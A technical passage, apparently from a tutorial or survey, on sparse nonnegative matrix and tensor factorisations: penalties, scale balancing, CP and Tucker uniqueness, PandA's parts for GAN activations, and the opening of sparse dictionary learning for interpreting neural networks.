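The sparseness of 0.8 imposed on CBCL was slightly above the average that plain NMF reached, so a similar result is unsurprising. The ORL results are stronger evidence, because the constraint produced parts there that plain NMF did not. Hoyer added that the ORL result was not very sensitive to the exact sparseness level.

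On the CBCL face photographs, Hoyer got parts of faces when he imposed a sparseness of 0.8 on the components W, and whole faces when he imposed it on the coefficients H. If each photograph can use only a few components, each component has to account for more of the photograph. The whole faces resembled the prototypes of vector quantisation, which is the extreme case of a sparse H, with a single nonzero coefficient per image.

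On the natural patches, however, a sparse H gave small oriented patterns, even though the only constraint on W was nonnegativity. Olshausen and Field had found something similar without the sign constraint in their 1996 paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*.

### Why sparse coefficients sometimes give local patterns

Olshausen and Field took 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, filtered to even out coarse and fine detail. They fitted 192 components by minimising the reconstruction error plus a cost on each patch's coefficients. For this cost they tried the absolute value (the L1 penalty) and two smooth alternatives, with similar results. The objective did not reward zeros in the components, but after about 400,000 presentations of patches, the great majority of them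 were confined to a small part of the patch, and each had a particular orientation and level of detail. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance. Principal components of natural patches were not localised.

They explained the localisation by the data, since natural scenes contain localised, oriented structures. Their tests on artificial images support this. They applied the same method to images made from a few active pixels, from a few gratings (stripes that fill the whole image), and from a few small oriented patterns, and each time the learned components matched the elements used to make the images. The gratings test is the informative one, because the same penalty that gave localised filters on photographs gave components that cover the whole image.

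These tests show that the method can recover ingredients it is given, but they don't show which properties of natural scenes produce the oriented filters. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the conditions under which sparse coding produces such filters are still unknown.

A sparse H can even lead to larger components than plain NMF finds. In the earlier *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002), Hoyer generated 3 × 3 pixel images from ten patterns: six single bars and four double bars, which are two pixels wide. Plain NMF with six components found the six single bars, which reproduce every image perfectly because a double bar is two single bars side by side. With ten components, it did not find all the single bars. Adding an L1 penalty on H, with every column of W at unit length, recovered all ten patterns.

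An image of one double bar, whose six pixels all equal 1, illustrates the difference. With two single-bar components, each with three pixels of 1/√3, both coefficients are √3 and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 3.46. With one double-bar component, whose six pixels are 1/√6, the only coefficient is √6, so the penalty is proportional to 2.45. Both reconstructions are perfect, so minimising the penalty selects the larger component.

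A sparse W makes the components local by construction, along whichever axis the rows of V represent. A sparse H limits each component to a subset of the inputs, but the components themselves are local only if the data consist of local patterns.

### Tests with known parts

Hoyer and his predecessors judged their components by eye. Spratling tested methods on images with known parts and counted how many parts each method found. The images had 8 × 8 pixels and were made from the 16 possible horizontal and vertical bars, each present with probability 1/8. Pixels where two bars crossed were no brighter than the rest of the bars, as when one object hides another, so the images were not exact sums of their parts. He fitted 32 components and repeated each test 25 times.

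With 100 images, a sparseness of 0.5 on W found 15.7 bars on average, and adding a sparseness of 0.7 on H raised this to 16. Most other NMF methods did poorly and often returned random pieces of bars. A sparseness of 0.7 on H alone was unreliable across the tests. Hoyer's L1 penalty on H did much better, and with 400 images it found every bar in every trial. This fits the rule above, since these images consist of bars.

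Spratling then made the parts unequal in size and frequency. In images of 16 × 16 pixels, each direction had seven bars one pixel wide and one bar nine pixels wide, and the horizontal bars appeared four times as often as the vertical ones. None of the NMF methods reliably found all 16 bars. NMF with an L1 penalty on H found them all in one trial out of 25, and no combination of Hoyer's two sparseness settings worked.

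Part of the problem was that the wide bars hid so much of the other bars. The sparseness setting also contributed, because it requires the same sparseness of every component. A narrow bar has 16 of the 256 pixels and a sparseness of 0.8, while a wide one has 144 and a sparseness of 0.27, so no single target suits both. Fixing the sparseness of the rows of H has a similar defect, since it assumes that all components appear in about the same share of the images. An L1 penalty with one λ does not fix the sparseness of each component.

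Spratling also doubted that the components NMF finds in faces are real parts. Some roughly match an eye or a mouth, but others are arbitrary blobs, and he argued that the constraints divide the faces in ways the photographs don't support. His own method, a neural network in which units compete for inputs, found the bars in most trials of every test, including the unequal one, but learned whole faces from the CBCL photographs. Nobody knows the true parts of a photographed face, so this result doesn't prove that whole faces are the right components. The bars tests do show that a method can return localised fragments when the actual parts are larger.

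## Why the scale of the factors must be fixed

Hoyer's L1 penalty on H required every column of W to have unit length. The example that introduced soft thresholding similarly required the coefficients to have unit length. Without such a condition, an L1 penalty on one factor has no effect on the best fit.

### A penalty on one factor alone

Let w be a column of W and h the matching row of H, so the component is the matrix wh. For any t > 1, replacing w with w/t and h with th leaves the component unchanged, because (w/t)(th) = wh. The reconstruction error therefore stays the same, while the L1 norm of the column falls from ‖w‖₁ to ‖w‖₁/t. The table shows this rescaling for w = (4, 2) and h = (1, 0.5).

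| t | w/t | th | L1 norm of w/t | L1 norm of th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | (0.4, 0.2) | (10, 5) | 0.6 | 15 | 15.6 |
| 100 | (0.04, 0.02) | (100, 50) | 0.06 | 150 | 150.06 |

If the objective penalises only W, increasing t always lowers it. Cohen and Leplat (2024), in *Efficient Algorithms for Regularized Nonnegative Scale-Invariant Low-Rank Approximation Models*, prove that, for any number of factors, if at least one has no penalty, the lowest value the objective can approach equals the lowest error without any penalty. The objective cannot go below that error because the penalty is never negative. It can approach that error because increasing t brings the objective for any factorisation as close as one likes to the error of that factorisation. But the problem has no solution, because the penalty is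 zero only if the whole penalised factor is zero, and then the approximation is zero too and cannot fit the data.

An algorithm still returns a result, but how sparse it is depends on when the algorithm stops. If h has length t, the update for w gives the same pattern, up to scale, as soft thresholding with λ/t in place of λ. Suppose the data consist of a single component with pattern c = (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2), λ = 1 and h starts at unit length. The first update of w keeps only the two largest entries and shrinks them. The unpenalised update of h then compensates by increasing the length of h to 1.3, which lowers the effective threshold to 0.77. The third entry becomes nonzero again in the fourth round and the fourth entry in the seventh. If the rounds continue, the fifth does too, and the pattern is no longer sparse.

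Hoyer sparseness and the ratio that Yang and colleagues penalised do not have this problem, because they ignore scale.

### Normalising the other factor

One remedy is to fix the length of each row of H when the penalty is on W, or of each column of W when the penalty is on H. Marmin, Goulart and Févotte (2022), in *Majorization-minimization for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-divergence*, call this the most common approach. The normalised factor then records only the shape of each component, and the other factor records its size. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders often constrain the length of the dictionary elements for the same reason.

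Updating W as if it had no constraint, then rescaling its columns to unit length and multiplying the rows of H to compensate, can increase the total cost. The rescaling leaves the error unchanged, but it changes the penalty on H, which can rise. Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015), in *Sparse NMF*, tried this on speech spectra with 1,000 components, and the total cost began to rise after a few iterations. When they instead wrote the normalised W into the objective and derived the update from that, the cost fell steadily, and the resulting components separated speech from noise better. The alternating method described earlier, with the penalty on W, avoids this problem because its update for h is already the best unit-length answer and it does not rescale w afterwards.

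The choice of norm also matters. Marmin and colleagues put an L1 penalty on H and required the entries of each column of W to sum to 1. They prove that this is equivalent to dropping the constraint and adding a penalty of λ‖w‖₁‖h‖₁ for each component wh. This penalty is symmetric in the two factors, and they conclude that it makes W and H sparse together. But when the factors are nonnegative, ‖w‖₁‖h‖₁ is the sum of all entries of wh, so the total penalty is λ times the sum of all entries of WH, which is the same for every nonnegative factorisation with the same product. If the error term is half the squared error, completing the square shows that the penalised fit is ordinary nonnegative factorisation of the data after subtracting λ from every entry.

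In Hoyer's double-bar example, the penalty is lower for one double bar than for two single bars when the columns have unit L2 length. If the columns sum to 1 instead, the coefficients are 3 and 3 for the single bars and 6 for the double bar, so the penalty is 6 either way.

### Penalising both factors

The other remedy is to penalise W and H together, with strengths λ_W and λ_H. At scale t, a component then costs

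λ_W‖w‖₁/t + λ_H‖h‖₁t.

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = √(λ_W‖w‖₁ / (λ_H‖h‖₁)), at which the two terms are equal. The component's cost at its best scale is therefore

2√(λ_W λ_H ‖w‖₁‖h‖₁).

This is called *balancing*. In the example, ‖w‖₁ = 6 and ‖h‖₁ = 1.5, and with both penalty strengths set to 1 the best scale is t = √4 = 2. Each factor then contributes 3, and the total penalty falls from 7.5 to 6, the lowest sum in the table. Rescaling cannot improve an optimal solution, so every component of it must satisfy λ_W‖w‖₁ = λ_H‖h‖₁.

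Papalexakis, Sidiropoulos and Bro derived this result in *From K-means to higher-way co-clustering* (2013) and pointed out that a researcher cannot use the two strengths to make W sparser than H, because they enter the cost only through their product. If λ_W = 100 and λ_H = 0.01, the best scale for the example becomes t = 200, with w = (0.02, 0.01) and h = (200, 100). The penalty on each factor is still 3, and neither the pattern of zeros nor the product of w and h has changed. The three researchers had wanted separate control because the groups they looked for in gene data might span 3 genes but 12 experimental conditions.

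Cohen and Leplat checked this on synthetic 30 × 30 matrices built from nonnegative factors with 30% of their entries set to zero. They fixed one penalty strength at 1 and varied the other, and the two fitted factors kept about the same number of nonzero entries throughout. Similar counts are unsurprising because the true factors were equally sparse, but if each strength controlled its own factor, the ratio between the counts would be expected to change.

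Papalexakis and colleagues addressed this problem by writing each component as a number ρ times two patterns with entries between 0 and 1, and penalising only the patterns. They also capped ρ at the largest entry in the data, since otherwise the fit could shrink both patterns and enlarge ρ. If a component's nonzero entries all equal that maximum, the L1 norm of each pattern is its number of nonzero entries, and each penalty strength controls its own factor. In weaker components, the pattern entries need not all reach 1, so one pattern can still be scaled up while the other is scaled down.

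### Whole components can vanish

Balancing also changes the kind of sparsity that the penalty produces. The penalty on a component now depends on the square root of its total size, s = ‖w‖₁‖h‖₁, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. A small component therefore adds more to the penalty than it reduces the error, even when it fits real structure.

The simplest case has one data value y, fitted by a product x = wh with both penalty strengths set to 1. With the best scaling of w and h, the objective is ½(y − x)² + 2√x. The best x is zero when y is below about 2.38, and jumps to about 1.59 just above that value. Soft thresholding instead increases an entry gradually from zero.

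*Implicit regularization in rLRA*, a tutorial by Cohen, shows such jumps in a full factorisation of a noisy 30 × 40 image made of three smooth bumps. As the common penalty strength on W and H increases, one component disappears abruptly at 0.75 and another at 5.2. A researcher who raises the strength to get smaller patches may lose a component instead. Cohen and Leplat say it is unclear which of the two effects will dominate, or when the solution is zero, sparse or dense.

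A squared L2 penalty of strength λ on each factor is equivalent to a penalty of 2λ‖w‖₂‖h‖₂ on each component. This is a group penalty with one group per component, so it can remove whole components while leaving the others dense, which is useful when the number of components is unknown. Without a sign constraint, the components can also be mixed to reduce the penalty, and the total becomes proportional to the sum of the singular values of WH.

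Cohen and Leplat tested this kind of rank selection on three-way arrays built from four nonnegative components, with a squared L2 penalty on all three factors. They fitted six components, and exactly four remained over a wide range of penalty strengths. The data contained almost no noise, so the test was easy. They could not prove that the penalty always lowers the rank.

The penalty that removes components also shrinks the ones that remain. He and Gu (2026), in *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column ℓ2,0 Regularization*, prove that the reconstruction error grows with the strength of the squared L2 penalty. They therefore use only a small squared L2 penalty to fix the scale, and remove components with a separate penalty on the number of nonzero columns.

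### More factors and mixed penalties

The same argument covers any number of factors and many penalties. Suppose the component is a product of n vectors x_1, …, x_n, and the penalty on x_i is λ_i g_i(x_i). Let p_i be the *degree* of g_i, meaning that multiplying x_i by a positive number a multiplies g_i by a to the power p_i. The L1 norm has degree 1 and the squared L2 norm has degree 2. Cohen and Leplat prove that at the optimum the quantity p_i λ_i g_i(x_i) has the same value β for every factor, where

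β = [(p_1 λ_1 g_1(x_1))^(1/p_1) × … × (p_n λ_n g_n(x_n))^(1/p_n)]^(1/P), with P = 1/p_1 + … + 1/p_n.

The component's total penalty is then βP. For example, with an L1 penalty of strength λ on each of three factors, the total is 3λ times the cube root of the product of their L1 norms.

The theorem requires g_i to be zero only for the zero vector. Total variation alone does not meet this condition, because it is zero for any constant pattern, but total variation plus an L1 norm does.

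Researchers who want localised patterns but have no reason to want sparse coefficients can put an L1 penalty on W and a squared L2 penalty on H. The balance condition is λ_W‖w‖₁ = 2λ_H‖h‖₂², and the cost of a component is about

1.89 (λ_W² λ_H)^(1/3) (‖w‖₁‖h‖₂)^(2/3).

Take an L1 penalty on w and a squared L2 penalty on h, both with strength 1. For w = (4, 2) and h = (1, 0.5), dividing w by 1.34 and multiplying h by 1.34 leaves their product unchanged but lowers the total penalty from 7.25 to 6.72. Because the L1 norm applies only to w, the penalty favours zeros in W and not in H. Once the scale is optimised, the two strengths still combine into one number, but that number is λ_W²λ_H. It would depend only on the product λ_Wλ_H if the two penalties had the same degree.

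Each remedy amounts to a different charge on a component.

| Penalty | Cost of a component at its best scale | Where it favours zeros |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on W, nothing on H | Approaches 0 | Nowhere |
| L1 on W, rows of H at unit L2 length | λ_W‖w‖₁‖h‖₂ | W |
| L1 on W, squared L2 on H | 1.89 (λ_W² λ_H)^(1/3) (‖w‖₁‖h‖₂)^(2/3) | W |
| L1 on both | 2√(λ_W λ_H ‖w‖₁‖h‖₁) | W and H |
| Squared L2 on both | 2√(λ_W λ_H) ‖w‖₂‖h‖₂ | Whole components only |

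The second and third rows contain the same norms raised to different powers. The power of 2/3 penalises small components more heavily, relative to large ones, than the unit-length version does. Cohen's tutorial describes the exact relation between the two formulations as an open question.

Balancing can also make individual weights in a neural network sparse. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) replaces each weight with a product of D numbers and trains the network with a squared L2 penalty on those numbers. With two factors, the penalty for a weight of 0.25 is smallest when both factors are 0.5. It is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, twice the weight's size. The smooth penalty on the factors therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the weight. With D factors, the paper shows that the penalty acts on the weight's size raised to the power 2/D, which favours zeros more strongly as D grows.

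### Scaling swamps

An optimal solution is balanced, but an alternating algorithm may take a very long time to reach balance. During these periods, which Papalexakis and colleagues named *scaling swamps*, the norms of the two factors slowly approach each other while the objective barely changes.

Cohen and Leplat analyse the smallest possible example, which fits a single number y by a product wh of two numbers:

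(y − wh)² + λ(w² + h²).

For λ below y, the best solution is w = h = √(y − λ), up to sign. With h held fixed, the best w is hy/(h² + λ). If λ is small compared with h², this is almost exactly y/h, which fits the data for the current h. So the first update gets the product nearly right even if w and h differ greatly in size, and each later update reduces that difference by only a tiny fraction.

Near the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error in w by about 1 − 4λ/y, so weaker penalties make convergence slower. With y = 10 and λ = 0.001, this factor is 0.9996, and halving the error takes about 1,700 rounds. In Cohen and Leplat's run, the product settled quickly, but the objective took at least 5,000 iterations to settle.

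Applying the balancing formula after each round solves this problem. It takes little computation and never raises the objective, so it does not endanger convergence. In Cohen's tutorial, the unbalanced algorithm starts from w = 0.2 and h = 5, with y = 1 and λ = 0.001. After 200 rounds, w is 0.64, h is 1.55, and the objective is 0.0028, compared with a best value of 0.0020. Rebalancing the starting pair gives w = h = 1, which brings the objective to 0.0020 before the first round.

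With L1 penalties, the starting scale also matters because if the starting values of h are too small, the first update sets w to zero, the next sets h to zero, and both stay at zero. Cohen and Leplat prevent this by first multiplying all the starting factors by the single number that minimises the objective.

In their larger synthetic tests, they deliberately unbalanced the starting point by multiplying one factor by 100. Rebalancing in every round gave clearly lower objective values when the penalty was weak, but it did not generally bring the components closer to the true ones. A fit stuck in a scaling swamp may therefore already have the right patterns at the wrong scale. Rebalancing did help recover the zeros in a sparse Tucker decomposition, where the unbalanced fits were denser than they should have been and removed surplus components less reliably.

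He and Gu found a similar benefit when choosing the number of components for a nonnegative factorisation. Equalising the norms of each column of W and the matching row of H kept the correct number over a wider range of penalty strengths on synthetic data. On the Swimmer drawings, equalising the norms reached the reference number earlier and with a lower reconstruction error.

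## Tensor factorisations with a sparse spatial factor

Activations from an image network have at least three axes, so let v_ijs be the activation of channel i in image j at position s. Flattening this array into a matrix merges images and positions into one axis. A tensor factorisation instead gives positions their own factor matrix, P, so a researcher can make P sparse without imposing sparsity on the channel and image factors.

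### The CP and Tucker decompositions

The CP decomposition, short for canonical polyadic, adds one more number to each product in the matrix factorisation:

v_ijs ≈ w_i1 h_1j p_s1 + w_i2 h_2j p_s2 + … + w_ik h_kj p_sk.

Each component now consists of a pattern over channels, a coefficient for each image, and a map over positions. For image j, the channels-by-positions matrix is V_j ≈ W D_j Pᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D_j holds that image's coefficients. All images share the same channel patterns and maps, and differ only in the coefficients that weight each pair.

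A CP factorisation needs far fewer numbers than a factorisation of the flattened matrix. For 1,000 images, 196 positions and 500 channels, the array has 98 million entries. Fifty components take about 9.8 million numbers with the flattened matrix and 84,800 with CP.

The cost is that each map comes with one channel pattern. If eight parts of a picture can each have three colours, CP needs 24 components, and each part's map appears in three of them. The Tucker decomposition avoids the repetition by allowing any pattern on one axis to combine with any pattern on the others. A small array G, the core, holds the strength of each combination:

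v_ijs ≈ Σ_a Σ_b Σ_c g_abc w_ia h_bj p_sc.

The Tucker-2 decomposition leaves one axis uncompressed. If that axis is the images, the model is V_j ≈ W G_j Pᵀ, where each image j has a full matrix of strengths G_j instead of CP's diagonal D_j.

### When CP is unique

The introduction gave three exact factorisations of the matrix [4 2; 2 4]. Suppose this matrix is V_1, the activations of two channels at two positions in one image, and a second image gives V_2 = [8 2; 4 4]. A CP decomposition must use the same W and P for both images. Only one of the three factorisations allows this. Its channel patterns are (2, 1) and (1, 2), each confined to one position. Both components have strength 2 in the first image, and they have strengths 4 and 2 in the second.

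When W and P are square and invertible, V_2V_1⁻¹ = W D_2D_1⁻¹ W⁻¹. The columns of W are therefore eigenvectors of a matrix we can compute from the data, and they are unique up to scale if each component has a different ratio between its two strengths. If the second image were only a brighter copy of the first, all the ratios would be equal and the columns would no longer be unique.

Kruskal's condition covers the general case. The k-rank of a factor matrix is the largest number k such that any k of its columns are linearly independent (for H, any k of its rows). As Tarasov and colleagues state it for an array with N axes, an exact CP decomposition with R components is unique, up to scale and order, if the k-ranks add up to at least 2R + N − 1. With three axes the sum must be at least 2R + 2, so 50 components need a sum of 102, and three k-ranks of 50 give 150. With two axes the sum must be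 at least 2R + 1, which no matrix factorisation can reach because neither k-rank can exceed R. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In a matrix factorisation, the sparsity penalty determines which of the possible mixtures of components is selected. In CP, the third axis can determine this instead, so the penalty only needs to remove small entries. Tucker components are not fixed in this way, because an invertible matrix can mix the columns of any factor if the core is changed to compensate. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that Tucker factors and cores are not directly interpretable.

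For some arrays, CP also has no best approximation with R components, because the error keeps falling as two components grow without limit and nearly cancel. Requiring the factors to be nonnegative prevents this, since the components then cannot cancel. An L1 penalty on P, with the other factors at unit length, also prevents it, because the penalty rises as the components grow.

### A penalty on the position factor

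With w and h at unit length, the update for a single map p is soft thresholding again. The value that position s would take without the penalty is

c_s = Σ_i Σ_j v_ijs w_i h_j,

which pools the evidence from all channels and all images. Suppose a part has strength 1 at some position in each of 100 images. Every h_j is then 0.1, so c_s is 10, while independent noise in c_s is no larger than it would be for one image. A threshold can separate the two much more easily than it could in the flattened matrix, where it would act on each image separately.

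Pooling weakens the signal from parts that move. If the same eye appears at 25 positions, with four of the 100 images for each position, c_s is only 0.4 at each one, and a penalty strong enough to remove the noise may remove the eye too.

The penalty on P does not favour zeros in W or H. If all three factors have L1 penalties, the penalty strengths combine into a single number, as with two factors.

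### Sparse higher-order PCA and its solvers

The standard fitting method, alternating least squares, solves for one factor at a time and then rescales its columns to unit length. Allen (2012), in *Regularized Tensor Factorizations and Higher-Order Principal Components Analysis*, proves that adding an L1 term to each least-squares step does not minimise the penalised objective. Each step penalises a column before it is rescaled, whereas the objective penalises it afterwards, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

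Allen (2012), in *Sparse Higher-Order Principal Components Analysis*, fits one component at a time instead. For a penalty on the map alone, the fit maximises

Σ_i Σ_j Σ_s v_ijs w_i h_j p_s − λ‖p‖₁,

with each of the three vectors at length 1 or less. When two vectors are fixed, the best third one has a closed form. For p it is the soft-thresholded c, rescaled to unit length. The method converges to a local optimum, subtracts the component from the data, and repeats. It is the three-way version of the penalised matrix decomposition, and the penalty can go on one, two or all three factors.

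Allen also corrects a common mistake in measuring how much variance CP components explain. Adding up their squared sizes works for the SVD, whose components are orthogonal, but CP components can be correlated. For example, two identical components of size 0.5 reproduce a component of size 1, yet their squared sizes add up to only 0.5. Allen's formula projects the data onto the span of each factor's columns and measures how much variance the projection keeps. The projection allows every combination of the columns, as Tucker does, so the result can exceed the variance that the CP sum explains.

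For nonnegative data, Wang and colleagues compared six solvers with equal L1 penalties on all factors. They mixed ten sparse signals into a 1000 × 100 × 100 array, added a little noise, and fitted 20 components to see whether the penalty would remove the extra ones. The table gives averages over 30 runs for three of the solvers. The error is the norm of the residual divided by the norm of the data.

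| Penalty strength | Proximal gradient: components left, error | Nonnegative least squares: components left, error | HALS: components left, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0, 0.008 | 19.9, 0.008 | 20.0, 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 19.8, 0.008 | 10.0, 0.008 | 20.0, 0.010 |
| 1 | 15.0, 0.008 | 10.0, 0.008 | 20.0, 0.036 |
| 3 | 10.7, 0.009 | 10.0, 0.009 | 20.0, 0.081 |

Proximal gradient takes a gradient step on the error and then applies the soft threshold. The nonnegative least-squares solver penalises the squared L1 norm of each row of a factor, so its penalty strengths are not directly comparable with those of the other solvers. HALS updates one column at a time and rescales the columns of every factor but the last to unit length. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of HALS to this rescaling. Their explanation is consistent with the balancing result, since an optimal solution spreads the penalty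 evenly over the factors and the rescaling prevents that.

The test was easy because the data did contain ten sparse components. On recordings of brain activity from 42 people, the number of components did not stabilise as the penalty grew. With proximal gradient, it fell from 40 with no penalty to 36, 27 and 21 at strengths of 100, 200 and 300.

### Rectangles and free shapes

If a CP component has separate vectors for height and width, its spatial pattern is nonzero only at pixels whose row and column entries are both nonzero. The pattern is therefore a rectangle, possibly with gaps. One component can cover two eyes at the same height, using one band of rows and two bands of columns, but a diagonal line across a 3 × 3 patch needs three components, one per pixel.

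Merging height and width into one position axis lets each spatial map be nonzero on any set of positions, which a product of a height vector and a width vector does not allow. On a 14 × 14 layer, each map then takes 196 numbers, compared with 28 for the two separate vectors.

The brain recordings give a rough measure of how much the limit increases the error. They cover 9 electrodes, 71 frequencies, 60 time points and 42 people. Wang and colleagues factorised them once with these four axes and once with frequency and time merged into a single axis of 4,260 points. With 40 components and no sparsity penalty, the proximal gradient solver left a relative error of 0.112 with separate axes and 0.090 with the merged axis. The squared errors were 1.25% and 0.80% of the data's sum of squares. Keeping the axes separate therefore gave about one and a half times the squared error, but used 182 numbers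 per component instead of 4,311.

Adding several rectangles together can produce other shapes, but the resulting picture can then be sparse even when the vectors behind it are not. *LOCUS* (Wang and Guo, 2020) addresses this problem for tables of connections between brain regions. It models the connection between two regions as a weighted dot product of two short vectors, one for each region. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) contain no zeros, yet with equal weights their dot product is zero. Wang and Guo therefore put the L1 penalty on the reconstructed connections. Their algorithm soft-thresholds the connections of one region, then finds the vector for that region that best reproduces the result. In simulations with 50 regions and three known patterns, this recovered the patterns more accurately than an L1 penalty on the vectors.

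Shastry, Batra and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the rectangular form in *Tensor-SAE*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active dictionary elements. In theirs, each element is the outer product of a colour vector, a height vector and a width vector. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs, so each element needs 67 numbers instead of 3,072.

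The sparsity term acts on the coefficients, not on the height and width vectors, yet the learned elements concentrated on small areas and had clean colours. A linear rule predicted well how changing a coefficient changed the picture (R² of about 0.93), though a decoder that adds up elements in proportion to their coefficients should behave roughly like that. The model lost some pixel accuracy but reconstructed images more efficiently for its size than a dense autoencoder and a convolutional one. Shastry and colleagues tested the method on photographs and did not apply it to a network's activations.

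### PandA: parts and appearances in image generators

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PANDA*, did factorise activations. They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into a picture through a stack of convolutional layers. A layer's activations form a grid of positions with many channels, and each position affects one patch of the final picture. Their model is the Tucker-2 form with merged positions,

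V_j ≈ W G_j Pᵀ,

which they write as Z_i = AΛ_iPᵀ. The columns of P are *parts*, nonnegative maps over positions. The columns of W are *appearances*, channel patterns of either sign. The entry of G_j in row a and column c gives the strength of appearance a at part c in image j.

The objective has no L1 term. It is the sum over images of

‖V_j − W(WᵀV_jP)Pᵀ‖², with P ≥ 0.

The model computes the strengths G_j as WᵀV_jP instead of fitting them freely, then reuses W and P to rebuild the activations. As a result, overlapping parts cause reconstruction error. Suppose the parts are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), and the true map equals the first part. Its dot product with the first part is 1 and with the second is 0.5, so the model rebuilds it as (0.71, 1.06, 0.35), which wrongly adds half of the second part. The error disappears only if the parts have unit length and are orthogonal, so minimising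 it pushes P towards both.

As in local NMF, exactly orthogonal nonnegative parts cannot overlap, because their dot product is a sum of nonnegative terms and is zero only if every term is zero. Each position therefore belongs to at most one part, so eight parts on a 14 × 14 grid can cover at most 24.5 positions each on average. The number of parts thus controls sparsity, as λ does in an L1 fit. Oldfield and colleagues found parts as large as a whole face when they used a small number of parts, and eyebrows and teeth when they used a larger number.

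The algorithm takes gradient steps on P, sets the negative entries of P to zero, takes gradient steps on W, and repeats. In ablations, maps with separate factors for height and width could not follow the regions of a face. When height and width were merged into one factor without a sign constraint, the maps spread over the whole picture. The maps formed separate local regions only when height and width were merged and the parts were nonnegative.

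The constraints determine the parts much more tightly than the appearances. The parts must be non-negative, and rotating two non-overlapping parts into each other gives one of them negative entries. The appearance factor W has no such constraint, and the objective depends on it only through WWᵀ, so any rotation of the appearances fits equally well. Oldfield and colleagues initialise W with the singular vectors of the activations, and they report that with a random start the first appearances no longer match the most common concepts in the same way. The initialisation therefore probably accounts for some of the clear labels, such as "skin" and "sky". However, they found a "background" appearance in all five generators they studied, and adding it to a region removed the object there.

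To edit a picture, they add a multiple of one appearance to the activations at one part and run the remaining layers. They score each edit by dividing the size of the change outside the target region by its size inside, so a lower score means a more local edit. The table gives means and spreads over 10,000 generated faces per edit.

| Edit | PandA | Best of five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1.04 ± 0.33 | 1.26 ± 0.70 |
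| Nose | 1.17 ± 0.44 | 1.70 ± 0.82 |
| Open mouth | 1.04 ± 0.39 | 1.24 ± 0.44 |
| Smile | 1.05 ± 0.38 | 1.87 ± 0.75 |

A score near 1 means that the total change outside the region is as large as the change inside. The outside is much bigger, so the change per pixel there is far smaller. PandA's advantage on the eyes is modest relative to the spread, and part of it comes from how the method works. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that their edits are more local because they directly change the activations at chosen positions. A hand-drawn mask would have the same advantage, and they show that one can draw such a mask or cut the eyes part in half to enlarge a single eye. The scores show that PandA edits precisely, but they are weaker evidence that the generator itself represents the eyes as a unit.

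Using one set of parts for all images also assumes that the images line up, which is roughly true of cropped portraits but not of animals or cars. For these, Oldfield and colleagues refine the shared parts for each image by holding W fixed and running about 100 more updates of P, which takes about an eighth of a second. The refined parts follow the object better, but each image then has its own P, so parts correspond across images only because they started from the same shared parts.

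They report two other limitations. An edit changes only the chosen region, so removing a tree leaves its shadow behind. Editing activations also tends to produce more visible artefacts than editing the generator's input vector.

### Orthogonality and L1 as routes to locality

The two approaches often agree. When a uniform background light turned the images into (2, 2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2), the two halves of the picture and the first two images fitted equally well as patterns in a nonnegative factorisation. Orthogonality selects the halves, because the two images overlap. An L1 penalty on the patterns, with unit-length coefficients, also selects the halves, because it totals 12 for them and 14.4 for the images.

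An L1 penalty and an orthogonality constraint differ when real parts overlap. Suppose there are three positions and two parts, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first part appears only in one image, at strength 3, and the second only in another, at strength 4. An L1 fit with two components can represent this, apart from shrinkage. Two orthogonal parts cannot, because the middle position can belong to only one of them. But if the L1 fit allows a third component, it can split the overlapping parts into three single positions, because this lowers the penalty from 6 + 8 = 14 to 3 + 5 + 4 = 12.

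Orthogonality needs no λ. It also causes no shrinkage, because WᵀV_jP gives the least-squares strengths when the columns of W and P are orthonormal. Its main weakness is that it produces zeros only when combined with nonnegativity. Principal components, for example, are orthogonal but usually nonzero everywhere. An L1 penalty produces zeros without a sign constraint.

The choice also depends on the axis, because positions in aligned pictures divide fairly naturally into separate regions but neurons do not. The weekday components that Shafran and colleagues found in a language model share a core set of neurons, and requiring non-overlapping patterns would restrict each of those neurons to a single day.

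## Sparse dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. If so, a factorisation with one component per feature needs more components than V has rows. Such a set of components is a *dictionary*. Researchers who fit dictionaries to neural networks call each component a *feature*, whether or not it matches a property of the input that the network uses.

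Let v be the column of V that holds the m activations for one input, and let h now be the matching column of H, which holds one coefficient for each of the k features. The task is to find a W with k larger than m, and a sparse h for every input, so that v ≈ Wh.

When there are more features than neurons, v = Wh usually has infinitely many solutions for h, even when W is known. For example, two neurons could have three features, w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (0.71, 0.71). Up to rounding, the activations (2, 2) then equal 2w_1 + 2w_2, 2.83w_3, or w_1 + w_2 + 1.41w_3. The L1 norms of these three sets of coefficients are 4, 2.83 and 3.41, so an L1 penalty on h selects the second, which uses only one feature.

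### Solving for the coefficients or predicting them

When W is fixed, the classic approach chooses h to minimise ½‖v − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁. A single soft-thresholding step no longer gives the answer, because the features overlap and the best value of one coefficient depends on the others. With nonnegative coefficients, a solver can repeat the step

h ← max(h + μWᵀ(v − Wh) − μλ, 0),

where μ is a small step size. This is the proximal gradient method again.

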